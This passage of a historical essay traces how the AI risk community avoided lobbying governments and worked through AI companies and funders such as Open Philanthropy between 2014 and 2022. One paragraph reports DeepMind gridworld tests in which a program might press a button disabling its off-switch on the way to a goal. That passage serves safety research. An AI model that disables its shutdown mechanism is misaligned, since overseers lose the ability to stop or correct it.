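But both governments had apparently reached this view without help from the AI risk community. They already understood that AI could be powerful, which was the part of the warning that people were afraid to spread. Silence could no longer keep that from them, and it also withheld the warning about losing control, which might have made them more careful. The fear still had some basis, because a plan to develop an AI industry is much less than a crash programme to build AGI, and a vivid account of superintelligence might still have moved a government from the first to the second. From 2017, though, this argument for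 silence was narrower than before.

The people who described the danger of races also called for research and planning. Allan Dafoe (2017) told a conference in Boston that AI could be "profoundly destabilizing" for international politics, and called for urgent research on strategy. Dewey wanted full-time experts to prepare plans for cooperation, so that nobody would have to invent a strategy "in a panic at the last minute". He said Open Philanthropy was already talking to government groups and think tanks, though it was "not really sure how to build this field". When someone asked him about slowing AI down, he replied that the community had no good way to do it and that it would take "a much larger community", but he did not propose building one by going to the public.

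### Hostile researchers and a polarised public

The fear of a backlash was mainly about AI researchers. In Karnofsky's account, efforts to publicise the risks lead to crude or exaggerated press stories, which make premature regulation more likely. Researchers who oppose such regulation then become hostile to any discussion of the risks. This would have seriously harmed the community, which needed those researchers to work out how to make AI safe. A campaign could therefore do damage even if it persuaded politicians, and its success with them might be the cause. One of Freitas-Groff's readers had a related concern, that the alignment problem is harder than most causes to explain accurately to a newcomer.

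In 2017 Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), looked for precedents in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*. Two of the fields he studied, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, had grown very slowly. Cryonics is the freezing of people whom medicine can no longer keep alive, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for tiny machines that would build almost anything atom by atom. In both fields, enthusiasts sought popular attention before doing much technical work, and were dismissive of the established scientists whose help they needed.

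The scientists responded by shutting them out. According to one cryonics supporter, biologists who study the effects of cold changed the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists from joining. They also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. When the American government set up a national nanotechnology programme in 2003, it largely excluded Eric Drexler, who had created the field of molecular nanotechnology.

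Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether any of this had made much difference. Both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful. The cases also provide little evidence about governments, because the scientists were reacting to publicity and to criticism of their own work. They are a reason to avoid sensational press coverage and to be polite to AI researchers, but give little reason to avoid a private meeting with a minister.

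Open Philanthropy, however, met fewer strong sceptics among AI researchers than it had expected. Before Karnofsky wrote his essay, he and his colleagues asked 35 researchers to talk about their plans, making a particular effort to include sceptics. They had spoken to 25 by the time he wrote it, about three-quarters of them senior industry researchers or tenure-track academics. Most of those with an opinion seemed broadly supportive. A year later, Dewey reported that finding common ground with researchers had been easier than expected.

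These conversations can't settle the matter. A few prominent researchers who were probably sceptical refused to talk, and others may have been polite because the foundation had money to give away. More importantly, Open Philanthropy was discussing its plans to fund research, and scientists who welcomed a grant for studying safety might still have been furious about a law that restricted their work.

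Freitas-Groff accepted that outreach might anger some researchers but doubted that this would outweigh the benefits of public and official pressure. He thought that if alignment was hard to explain, that might be a reason to spend more on explaining it. He also expected that confrontational campaigns would cause polarisation but careful, friendly ones would not. Neither he nor the people he disagreed with had tested this on the public.

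### Laws that are hard to undo

Of the fears about acting early, lock-in was the one most closely tied to the idea that nobody knew what to ask for. Flynn wrote that policy tends to continue in the direction it starts, and that it is hard to pass the exact opposite of a law that people have recently lobbied for and won. Companies adapt to a law, officials build careers on enforcing it, and its supporters look foolish if they ask for its repeal two years later.

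An example shows why this can favour waiting. Suppose a law is impossible to reverse and is equally likely to do good worth 1 or harm worth 1. Passing it today is worth 0 on average. If a few years of research would reveal whether the law is good or harmful, waiting for the answer is worth 0.5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that the law is good and it would otherwise not be passed.

Flynn offered no example of a harmful law that had persisted, and his argument is much stronger for measures that are hard to reverse. A legislature can change a research budget every year and close a useless advisory body, but a treaty or a system of legal liability is much harder to replace. His list of unanswered questions included both kinds of measure.

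In their paper, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn warned of "ill-conceived regulation being rushed through in haste", but they expected this to happen when AI was already changing the world quickly. They noted that countries typically need years or decades to agree on international norms and put them into practice. If so, governments that start late are the most likely to pass bad laws in a hurry. Bostrom and colleagues wanted adaptable rules and governments able to decide quickly. Both would reduce the danger of lock-in without requiring governments to wait for certainty.

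Flynn thought there might be only a "very narrow window" in which to act, and wanted many trained people ready to mobilise when it came. Muehlhauser had studied a precedent in the free-market movement. From the 1940s the economist Friedrich Hayek urged its supporters to win over academics and other intellectuals rather than chase quick political victories. When inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s and governments looked for new ideas, the movement had a well-developed set ready. But Muehlhauser thought that luck had played a very large part, and that the biggest reason for the movement's success may have been support from big business, which stood to gain from its policies. People who wanted governments to restrain AI development could not count on similar support.

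### Objections to waiting

The most thorough objection was a long comment that klevanoff left under Flynn's post. The EA Forum page *All of klevanoff's Comments + Replies* identifies the writer only by that username. Klevanoff claimed "an inside vantage point" on Washington policy circles. Nobody can check this claim, but much of the argument does not depend on it.

Klevanoff agreed with most of the post, including the claim that a consensus existed, but thought that waiting also created path dependence. If AI strategists made no recommendations, klevanoff expected "the implementation of less considered policy", because other people would make recommendations and most of them would care less about rigour and human welfare. Those people would also gain reputation and contacts by being early, which would give them more influence later.

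This changes the calculation above. Suppose there is a probability q that someone less careful gets an irreversible law passed while the strategists are waiting, and that such a law is worth −0.5 on average. The value of waiting falls to

0.5 × (1 − q) − 0.5 × q = 0.5 − q.

If an early law would have kept out the worse law, waiting is better only while q is below 50%. Above 50%, waiting is worse even than passing a law that is as likely to do harm as good. The numbers are only an illustration of what the two sides disagreed about. Flynn was concerned with how much people would learn by waiting, and klevanoff with what others would do in the meantime.

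Klevanoff had some evidence that others were about to act. Besides China's plan, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington defence think tank, had started an AI programme and was hiring. Policymakers in Washington had paid little attention to AlphaGo but had "definitely noticed" Putin's remark. This made the first description of AI they heard especially important. Klevanoff thought it would probably be much better for them to meet the subject through safety than through "national military advantage", and so saw the fear of races as a reason to speak early.

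Starting soon had other advantages. Critics can improve a proposal once it is public, and they usually have time to do so because research seldom becomes law quickly. People can also learn from reversible mistakes made early, while the consequences are small. Even so, klevanoff asked the community only to question its consensus and decide how much uncertainty it was willing to accept, not to act immediately.

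Other readers doubted that the research Flynn was waiting for would ever give a clear answer. One pointed out that some opportunities to influence policy might last only one to five years, and suggested that trying things and learning from the results might be better. If that reader was right, waiting would never yield the 0.5 it seems to be worth. Freitas-Groff also thought some goals were already within reach, such as more coordination between the main developers and rules for autonomous weapons short of a ban. Setting up institutions to deal with these could be useful later, when more powerful AI was near.

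A reader with experience of the medical establishment questioned whether Flynn's method suited the subject. This reader wrote that if ten clever effective altruists theorised about how medicine works, they would produce nonsense that an experienced insider could refute in minutes. Governments are complicated organisations too. If AI strategy depends on how they behave, people who avoid dealing with them until the strategy is clear may miss the experience they need to work it out.

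## Influencing AI companies instead of governments, 2014 to 2022

Many of the people who thought it was too early to ask governments for anything were already working with AI companies. They joined safety teams at the leading companies, gave one of them money in return for a board seat, and proposed commitments that all of these companies could make.

### The case for starting with companies

There were very few companies to persuade. In 2017 Open Philanthropy looked for organisations outside universities and government that were trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the field and employed top researchers. DeepMind and OpenAI were the only two it was confident met these criteria. Their founders already accepted that AI could be catastrophic, while hardly any legislators did. Open Philanthropy argued in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that such organisations would probably be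 essential for making safety research possible and respectable, and for shaping policy discussions if transformative AI seemed close.

Leung, then an FHI researcher, argued in a 2018 talk that states were badly equipped to lead on AI governance (transcript published as *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, 2019). Laws treat a technology as fixed, so they go out of date when it changes quickly. Governments also understand little about AI, and Leung expected them either to clamp down early out of fear or to do "too little too late". A state's authority mostly stops at its borders, while large companies already operate across the world and see new results before anyone else.

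She thought a prudent company would behave as a regulator would want, out of self-interest rather than kindness. Doing so could help it avoid worse rules later, since biotechnology companies that failed to engage early had ended up with product bans and export controls. Customers and employees could also punish a company, as Google, Amazon and Microsoft had recently found, and a company needs a functioning world in which to sell its products. As a precedent, she described the companies that make DNA to order. They began screening orders for malicious uses on their own initiative, and American policy followed a couple of years later.

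Some of these incentives are weaker than they look. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that fears disaster may still cut precautions to beat a rival. The wish to avoid worse rules motivates companies only if they expect governments to act, and people who held back from governments did nothing to make that more likely. Leung herself said that companies could lead but were not sufficient. They can't pass laws, and outside organisations are often needed to check that they keep their word. She added that some companies might care a lot about safety while others "really just don't" and can get away with it.

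### Safety teams

Both laboratories had safety researchers by 2017. Fortune (2017) reported that DeepMind's researchers tested learning algorithms in simple games on a two-dimensional grid to study, among other things, how to turn off a system that had become dangerous and how to prevent unintended side effects. In one game, the program might be switched off on its way to a goal unless it first pressed a button that disabled the switch. The two standard algorithms they tried couldn't solve the full set of problems satisfactorily.

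That same year, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method for training AI on human judgements. People compare two examples of a system's behaviour, and the system learns to produce more of what they prefer. OpenAI later used this method to make ChatGPT follow instructions, so the safety researchers' work also helped create a very successful product.

The effective altruism movement encouraged people to take these jobs, and its main careers charity, 80,000 Hours, advertised them. The movement hoped that safety researchers would have access to the most advanced systems and some influence over important decisions. By 2022 they had the access. Alexander wrote in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022) that the safety teams did good work, were well funded by the companies and could study the latest models. Their influence was less secure, because executives still decided what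 to build and when to release it.

### DeepMind's ethics board

The ethics board that Google promised when it bought DeepMind was supposed to provide outside control, but the public learned almost nothing more about it after the meeting at SpaceX in August 2015. In January 2017 The Guardian reported that DeepMind had consistently refused to say who was on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met.

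DeepMind opened a research unit on ethics and society that October. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote that technologists must take responsibility for the effects of their work. But Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) pointed out that the unit was not the promised board. The article also reported that the board had first convened in early 2016, months after the meeting at SpaceX, which suggests that outsiders knew little about the board.

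DeepMind's managers also spent years negotiating for more independence. They proposed a partial separation from Google and a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. Google had bought DeepMind and covered its losses ever since, so it saw no financial sense in giving up control. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The founders had been in a strong position in January 2014, when Facebook also wanted to buy the company, but after the sale they had no comparable way to make Google keep its promise.

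### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with a larger proposal, and in March 2017 it recommended $30 million in general support over three years, for which it received no shares. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee the company's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, basic research and close analysis of the policy problems that AI might create.

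Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended on this partnership. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, but believed that OpenAI had since moved closer to its own view.

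Ben Hoffman, who had also criticised OpenAI's founding, doubted that the money mattered much to OpenAI. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), he argued that OpenAI was really getting an endorsement as a safety venture, in what he called "mutual validation". By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy did want safety research to gain legitimacy from a leading laboratory, and that could hardly happen without the laboratory gaining some legitimacy from the safety community.

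The grant also gave Open Philanthropy little financial power over OpenAI, which had other sources of money and could manage without Open Philanthropy if they disagreed. Open Philanthropy was pleased that OpenAI had these other sources. It preferred not to provide too much of any organisation's budget, because the organisation might become accountable only to its donor.

In early 2018 OpenAI listed its directors as Brockman, Sutskever, Karnofsky and Altman. Karnofsky was the only one who had not helped found OpenAI. While he was on the board, OpenAI set up a profit-making company and took $1 billion from Microsoft. He left in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy before moving to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, became a director the same year. Board discussions are confidential, so Karnofsky's influence is hard to establish, but the grant certainly secured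 him a vote and regular access. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) roughly estimated that 35% to 90% of the grant supported work on AI governance. That would be $10.5 million to $27 million, a large sum for governance work at a single company.

### Promises about races and profits

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter that addressed race dynamics. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI also declared that its main fiduciary duty was to humanity.

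If OpenAI kept this promise, a rival in the lead would no longer have to cut precautions to stay ahead of it. But OpenAI alone would decide whether the rival deserved help. Its founders had started the company because they didn't trust Google with AGI, and if they still felt that way, the promise would not apply to DeepMind, the most likely rival. The promise also covered only the last stage before AGI, so OpenAI was free to compete as hard as it liked until then. OpenAI wrote in the same charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. Nothing had triggered the promise by the end of 2022, and it did not delay ChatGPT.

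In 2020 FHI researchers also proposed a "windfall clause", a company's advance commitment to give away part of its profits if AI made them enormous, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output. Signing would cost a company little, since it would probably never have to pay. The clause would spread the benefits of AI and might also reduce the pressure to race, because losing is less frightening if the winner has to share. No leading laboratory is known to have signed one by the end of 2022, though OpenAI had a related arrangement that limited the returns its investors could earn.

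### The founding of Anthropic

In 2021 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which they presented as an even more safety-conscious laboratory. Much of its funding came from the AI risk community. Tallinn led the first investment round, which Moskovitz joined. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major donor to effective altruist causes, led a second round of $580 million in 2022.

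Anthropic's founders wanted a company at the frontier of AI whose culture and governance they could shape from the start. They had been among the people best placed to influence OpenAI from inside, and their departure suggests they found this influence inadequate. By the end of 2022, Anthropic had published safety research and trained a chatbot, Claude, which it had not yet released to the public. This is some evidence that it was more cautious than OpenAI. But it had also become another competitor and would need much more money to keep up.

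### Alexander's comparison with the oil industry

Readers of Alexander's posts on AI safety most often asked him why people who feared AI didn't oppose the companies building it, or press for regulation to slow them down. In his August 2022 essay, he compared AI safety to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" that included both oil companies and environmentalists. Exxon and Greenpeace would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron.

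His main answer was that a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt those susceptible to shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would overtake them. He asked whether people would rather see OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook build it in 2044. Regulation could restrain Facebook too, but he then asked the same question about China in 2048. He stressed that he had made up these dates. He wrote that if the real choice was between 2030 and 2060, the extra 30 years might transform alignment research.

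Alexander also listed the harm a fight with the companies might do. Safety researchers could lose their funding and their access to the latest models. AI researchers in general, who were mostly neutral or friendly towards safety work, might come to see its supporters the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. The companies might also stop cooperating on voluntary measures, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results, which one group was then trying to negotiate. Hassabis had sometimes said that he might slow DeepMind down as it approached superintelligence.

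These are better arguments against shaming companies than against regulating them. A law also applies to companies that can't be shamed, so the worry about Facebook is a reason to legislate. Alexander recognised this and considered several kinds of rule, including one that would let only three large companies research AGI, slowly and carefully. He disliked that idea as "a sort-of-libertarian" but would accept it if necessary. He thought regulation had effectively stopped whole industries before, such as nuclear power in the United States, so his objection to relying on it was mainly about China. The strength of that objection depends on how far behind China was. He thought an agreement with China would be very hard to reach, but when AI policy specialists asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, he conceded the point.

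He had less success when he asked those specialists what their plan was. They told him things like "I think somebody else is working on the plan", or that the plan might be a secret. Five years earlier, Flynn had advised people to wait for research that would show what to ask for.

*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, offered a simpler reason for the alliance. It said that people on both sides believed humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AI was the best tool for reaching it, whereas oil companies and environmentalists share no comparable goal. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Katja Grace thought the lack of interest in slowing AI was a misjudgement. She cautioned that she had seen only her own part of a large community and that people in Washington might think differently.

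### Did these ties discourage calls for regulation?

The personal ties were close. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that Dario Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, who later became president of Anthropic. By 2022 Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of the community's most important donors, had invested in Anthropic, which strict regulation might have slowed. Someone who wanted a grant, a job or an invitation had reasons to stay on good terms with the laboratories, whether or not anyone applied pressure.

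Alexander's essay is the best evidence that people weighed these interests, since he gave the loss of access as a reason to avoid conflict. In 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran an AI company himself, and a co-writer who signed as Gabe also described this motive, but more critically. They accused safety researchers of hiding their belief that AI progress should stop, and claimed the researchers did this to "keep ties with labs" and to seem reasonable to politicians. They based this on private conversations and described most of the people only in general terms. Several readers objected. One argued that a person can honestly campaign for a $15 minimum wage while preferring $20, and another suspected that many people had stayed silent because they didn't think AI progress should stop.

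Neither the timing nor the pattern among organisations fits this explanation well. Yudkowsky preferred research to politics in 2008, before either laboratory existed, and Karnofsky called early regulation potentially counterproductive in 2016, before he joined OpenAI's board. MIRI didn't lobby even though it didn't depend on the laboratories. FLI had ties to them through Musk's money and Tallinn's investments, but it lobbied the EU to impose legal duties on such companies.

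Open Philanthropy defended its closeness to OpenAI as necessary, because it expected to understand AI better and influence decisions only by working with the people making those decisions. It disclosed the personal relationships along with the grant, held no shares in OpenAI, and planned to ask each year whether the partnership had changed anything. The first two measures let outsiders judge the conflict of interest but didn't remove it, and the yearly review would be done by the same people who had chosen the partnership.

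The laboratories could reply that they were talking to governments themselves. Clark (2018), testifying to Congress for OpenAI, described AI safety as the study of keeping increasingly powerful systems "predictable and interpretable". That description is accurate but much calmer than Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's. Officials who learned about AI safety this way were also hearing from a company they might one day have to regulate.

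The ties with companies therefore can't explain why researchers first held back, but they probably prolonged the restraint. By 2022 a public campaign for strict regulation would have put friendships, jobs and research access at risk, which was hardly true in 2013. The effect was probably strongest among people who worked at the laboratories or hoped to.

### What happened to the promises after 2022

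In early 2023 OpenAI said that its promise to assist other projects and its limit on investors' returns helped align its incentives with a good outcome. That November its board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman. Toner was among the directors who voted for this. The board's stated complaint was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, not that he had neglected safety. Altman returned within days after the staff revolted, and Toner left the board. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, wrote that the new directors were putting more pressure on the company to deliver returns and that another such dismissal was unlikely. The non-profit board still had legal control but had been unable to use it against a chief executive whom the employees and investors wanted to keep.

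OpenAI also weakened its written commitments. It dropped the limit on returns when it restructured in 2025. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the 2024 version of the mission no longer mentioned safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, linked the removal of the word "safely" to the restructuring. According to Willison, an agreement that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

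The day before, Altman (2026) had set out a new list of commitments for OpenAI in *Our principles*. He expected that OpenAI would at times need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but he did not repeat the 2018 charter's promise to stop competing. The charter, including that promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June.

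## Why the main funder still hesitated in 2020 and 2021

Three years after Flynn reported a consensus against proposing policies too early, Open Philanthropy was still reluctant to back particular laws. Luke Muehlhauser, who by then led its grantmaking on AI governance, explained why in two posts. Open Philanthropy published the official post, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, in 2020. *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (Muehlhauser, 2021) gave his own views to readers already familiar with effective altruism.

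Muehlhauser did want donors to influence governments eventually. He opened the official post with a success from 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force that wrote a report on the danger, and Ash Carter and others presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn recalled that the senators built a consensus within three to four weeks. By 2013 the programme they created had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

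In 1991 it was fairly obvious that fewer unguarded warheads would make the world safer. Muehlhauser knew of few AI policies whose benefits were as clear.

### Sign uncertainty

Muehlhauser was looking for what he called intermediate goals, which are more specific than "reduce the risk from AI" but broader than a single project. In global health, cheaper malaria vaccines would be one. For AI, he found it hard to identify goals that would clearly improve the outcome. The difficulty was again sign uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether achieving a goal would help, rather than whether it could be achieved. A successful campaign for a harmful law leaves everyone worse off, which is worse than losing donors' money on a failed campaign for a useless one.

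One of Muehlhauser's examples was tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risk or might increase it by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Karnofsky had leaned towards thinking in 2016 that early regulation would be counterproductive, but Muehlhauser treated the question as open.

His other example was faster AI progress. Faster economic growth might make politics less of a fight over fixed shares, but people would have less time to develop and test safeguards. Slowing AI down could also either help or hurt, according to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). A delay leaves more time for other dangerous technologies to cause a catastrophe, and it could create a "hardware overhang", a stock of unused computing power that lets AI advance abruptly later. Yet the same paper recommended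 raising awareness of existential risk, especially among key decision makers, so a person could be unsure about most policies and still want to warn officials.

Muehlhauser reversed his position at least once. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, published in April 2023, he wrote that a year earlier he had weakly favoured government funding for American chip factories and AI research. He now weakly expected it to do harm, partly because it might bring transformative AI sooner, and he added that more analysis "could flip me back" (Muehlhauser, 2023).

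### What a chance of harm does to a grant

Open Philanthropy's post illustrates the cost of sign uncertainty with a $1 million grant. Suppose the grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is:

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit.

Now suppose it also has a 20% chance of destroying 100 units, which leaves a 40% chance of no effect:

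0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit.

The grant is still twice as likely to do a lot of good as a lot of harm, but each unit of expected benefit now costs twice as much. Its expected value would fall to zero if harm became as likely as good.

| Chance of destroying 100 units | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| 10% | 30 units | about $33,000 |
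| 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |
| 30% | 10 units | $100,000 |
| 40% | 0 units | no expected benefit |

The size of the harm matters as much as its probability. Many people believe that a few charitable projects do vastly more good than the rest. *Counterproductive Altruism* (Kokotajlo and Oprea, 2020), which Muehlhauser cited, argues that the reasons for believing this also suggest that a few do vastly more harm. In Muehlhauser's example, a 1% chance of destroying 4,000 units would cancel all 40 units of expected benefit. But people can imagine a 1% chance of disaster for almost any political project, so a funder who counts only the disasters will reject nearly all of them, even though people can often imagine a 1% chance of triumph too.

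The same numbers show when it pays to wait. Take the grant with a 20% chance of harm, and suppose a year's research would reveal whether it is harmful. The funder could then refuse it if so, and the expected benefit would rise from 20 units to 40. This ignores the cost of the research and assumes that the opportunity will still be there. Let r be the chance that it will be, and s the chance that the research gives an answer. If the funder makes the grant anyway when there is no answer, waiting is worth:

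r × (20 + 20s).

The case for waiting depends heavily on how likely the research is to succeed. If success is certain, waiting is better as long as the opportunity has more than a 50% chance of lasting the year. If the research has only a 10% chance of success, the opportunity must have at least a 91% chance of lasting for waiting to be better.

### Three bottlenecks

In 2021, Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants in AI governance, and he blamed three bottlenecks.

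The most basic problem was a shortage of people. He estimated that the world had only a few thousand committed longtermists, compared with about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters in the United States. Very few of these longtermists had the skills and experience to work on AI governance, so most of the grants he oversaw supported people who, as far as he knew, did not share the longtermist outlook and might never have heard of it.

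Open Philanthropy could have hired more such people if it had known what to ask them to do, but it also lacked what Muehlhauser called strategic clarity. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other "veterans" of the field, and reported "very little consensus" on which ones would do more good than harm. The veterans disagreed even about whether slower AI progress would be safer, and whether anyone could reliably align a superhuman system built with methods like those in use at the time. He thought they might agree less than they had a few years earlier, perhaps because there were more of them.

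Research might have provided the missing clarity, but he found it difficult to define useful research projects for people who did not think about the problem as longtermists do. Information hazards were the reason in only a minority of cases, he thought. More often, how to approach a question depended on which outcomes the researcher cared about. The work was therefore left to the few longtermists available.

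Several people, including Muehlhauser, had tried to answer the strategic questions over the previous years, but he wasn't sure they had made much progress. In 2017 Flynn had expected recommendations to follow once researchers had disentangled the questions. In terms of the example above, s had turned out to be low, which weakened the case for waiting. But Muehlhauser still hoped for a breakthrough within a few years.

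His report is good evidence of what one well-placed funder heard, but he did not name the veterans or publish their answers. He also wrote that Open Philanthropy did not need experts to agree before spending large sums on a goal. He thought the disagreement mattered because it reflected real ignorance.

Open Philanthropy later commissioned a more systematic study, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. Researchers wrote to 229 people in October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and received 107 replies. They asked respondents how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals.

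People who disagree about strategy can still agree on precautions. In a later survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), 51 experts agreed, on average, with each of 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do. Almost all wanted the companies to assess risks before releasing a model and to let outsiders audit it. The statements were about companies, but a legislature could require either measure.

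### Preparing for "crunch time"

Like Flynn in 2017, Muehlhauser advised people to prepare while nobody could say what to ask governments for. He suggested that longtermists build credibility through "many years of dedicated service" and keep studying the problem.

He thought their influence might matter most in an "AI crunch time", a period of one to twenty years when people would make the most important decisions about transformative AI. If one came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to fifteen years. He expected technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other countries to make many of the decisions, along with the leading AI companies and perhaps a few chip companies.

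By these dates, a person starting out in 2021 had between four and nearly forty years. Four years is enough to become a junior official or a congressional aide, but seldom enough to reach a post with much authority. The advice was therefore much better suited to the later part of his range. He also noted that many of the most important decisions might come before crunch time, without anyone recognising their importance. He called his advice tentative and hoped that some people would try quite different strategies.

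### Had anyone tried ordinary planning?

Muehlhauser had warned that working out intermediate goals was very hard. A commenter called weeatquince, who had advised governments on long-term decisions, replied that this was sharply contrary to their experience, and thought almost nobody had tried. A serious attempt would have produced, for example, lists of possible goals, descriptions of plausible futures, or exercises in which officials rehearse a crisis, and weeatquince had seen very little of this. People at organisations such as GovAI, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, FLI and CSER repeatedly told weeatquince, when asked about gaps in research, that nobody was doing policy research of this kind.

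The commenter also suggested the goal of making sure that the people in charge during crunch time were well equipped to make decisions. One step towards this would be to establish who is responsible when armed forces buy AI systems. It is hard to see how that could make a catastrophe more likely.

Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of such work in private, but that it had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already sympathise with its conclusions. Because the work was private, outsiders could not criticise or improve it. There was no consensus even on making governments better informed about AI, but in some cases the objection was that this "won't be that important / decisive", not that it would do harm. That is a much weaker reason for holding back than sign uncertainty.

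*A practical guide to long term planning*, published that October, described the same divide more generally. Longtermist theorists wondered why policymakers ignored them, while practitioners wondered why academics produced nothing they could use.

### Doing nothing also has an unknown sign

If nobody knows whether tighter regulation would help, the value of leaving AI unregulated is uncertain too. Muehlhauser's example gives refusing a grant a value of zero. That is correct if the funder compares the grant with what would otherwise happen, including what other lobbyists would do. But a funder who assumes that policy won't change without the grant overlooks klevanoff's 2017 point that less careful people may fill the gap.

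Ian David Moss, who had dealt with several effective altruist funders, wrote in August 2022 that they almost never assessed the risks of not acting, which he thought was a mistake. A cautious funder could answer that knowing equally little about both options is no reason to spend a million dollars on one of them, but it would still need to examine the risks of not acting.

Moss was responding to *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* (weeatquince, 2022), a complaint about a smaller donor in the same movement. The fund had rejected all five policy applicants that weeatquince listed, including a group that wanted to run a mass campaign, though none of the applications weeatquince knew of focused on AI. Asya Bergal, who ran the fund and also worked at Open Philanthropy, confirmed that she set a much higher bar for projects that involved policymakers than for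 policy research. Such projects might promote harmful policies, make an issue partisan, give longtermists a bad name, or discourage better advocates from entering the field.

Moss replied that a new law has to get past so many competing interests that bad ideas seldom survive. Bergal agreed that most grants were unlikely to lead to harmful policies or partisanship. She had turned projects down mainly because she expected little benefit from them. Many were about AI, and she thought "we don't have very good concrete asks for policymakers in this space". Muehlhauser said he broadly agreed with her.

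The exchange shows that some people wanted to take AI policy to governments before ChatGPT and that a funder turned them away, but not that they would have succeeded. In two years of policy work, weeatquince had always found low-risk things to recommend on AI, but thought British AI policy had only a minimal chance of reducing existential risk, because politicians did not yet consider the subject worth serious discussion.

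### The effect of a high bar

Open Philanthropy compared grants by their expected benefit per dollar and funded only those above a threshold. It had not yet settled on a threshold for its longtermist grants, but suppose it required at least one unit of benefit per $40,000. The grant with no chance of harm would pass at $25,000 per unit, while the one with a 20% chance of harm would fail at $50,000, even though it would do more good than harm on average. Open Philanthropy could therefore refuse a grant without thinking the project harmful.

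A high bar for grants makes sense for a donor who can do more good with the money elsewhere or save it for later. Political projects have more trouble meeting that bar than most other work, because they usually fail and their benefits are difficult to estimate. A campaign may also need years of support before it has any results. When one donor supplies most of a small field's money, a project that narrowly misses that donor's bar may never start.

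A commenter called aogara wrote in the 2022 discussion that the people making these estimates also had little experience of politics, as neither of Open Philanthropy's two AI governance staff had worked in government or a policy organisation. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that people with policy backgrounds would be more optimistic. People with that experience might still have been better at telling which dangers were realistic.

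### What the reasoning allowed

Sign uncertainty did not rule out all contact with governments. In 2020 Muehlhauser listed four kinds of work that Open Philanthropy still wanted to fund:

- research on how AI might develop and which goals would help
- research and advocacy for the few goals it had come to favour
- finding and supporting talented people who wanted to work on AI governance
- training and advice for governments and companies, including on competition between great powers

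One of Open Philanthropy's favoured goals was to make people more aware of how hard it is to be confident that an advanced AI system will behave safely. An official who understood this would have understood much of the community's warning. Open Philanthropy was also willing to fund work on immediate problems by people with no interest in transformative AI, provided the work had a decent chance of improving how transformative AI turned out.

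Like the consensus of 2017, this reasoning better explains why draft laws were lacking than why plain warnings about catastrophic risk were rare. Muehlhauser was also willing to name policies while still uncertain. In April 2023 he tentatively endorsed twelve, none of them his own invention, and cautioned that there were still many ways they could do more harm than good.

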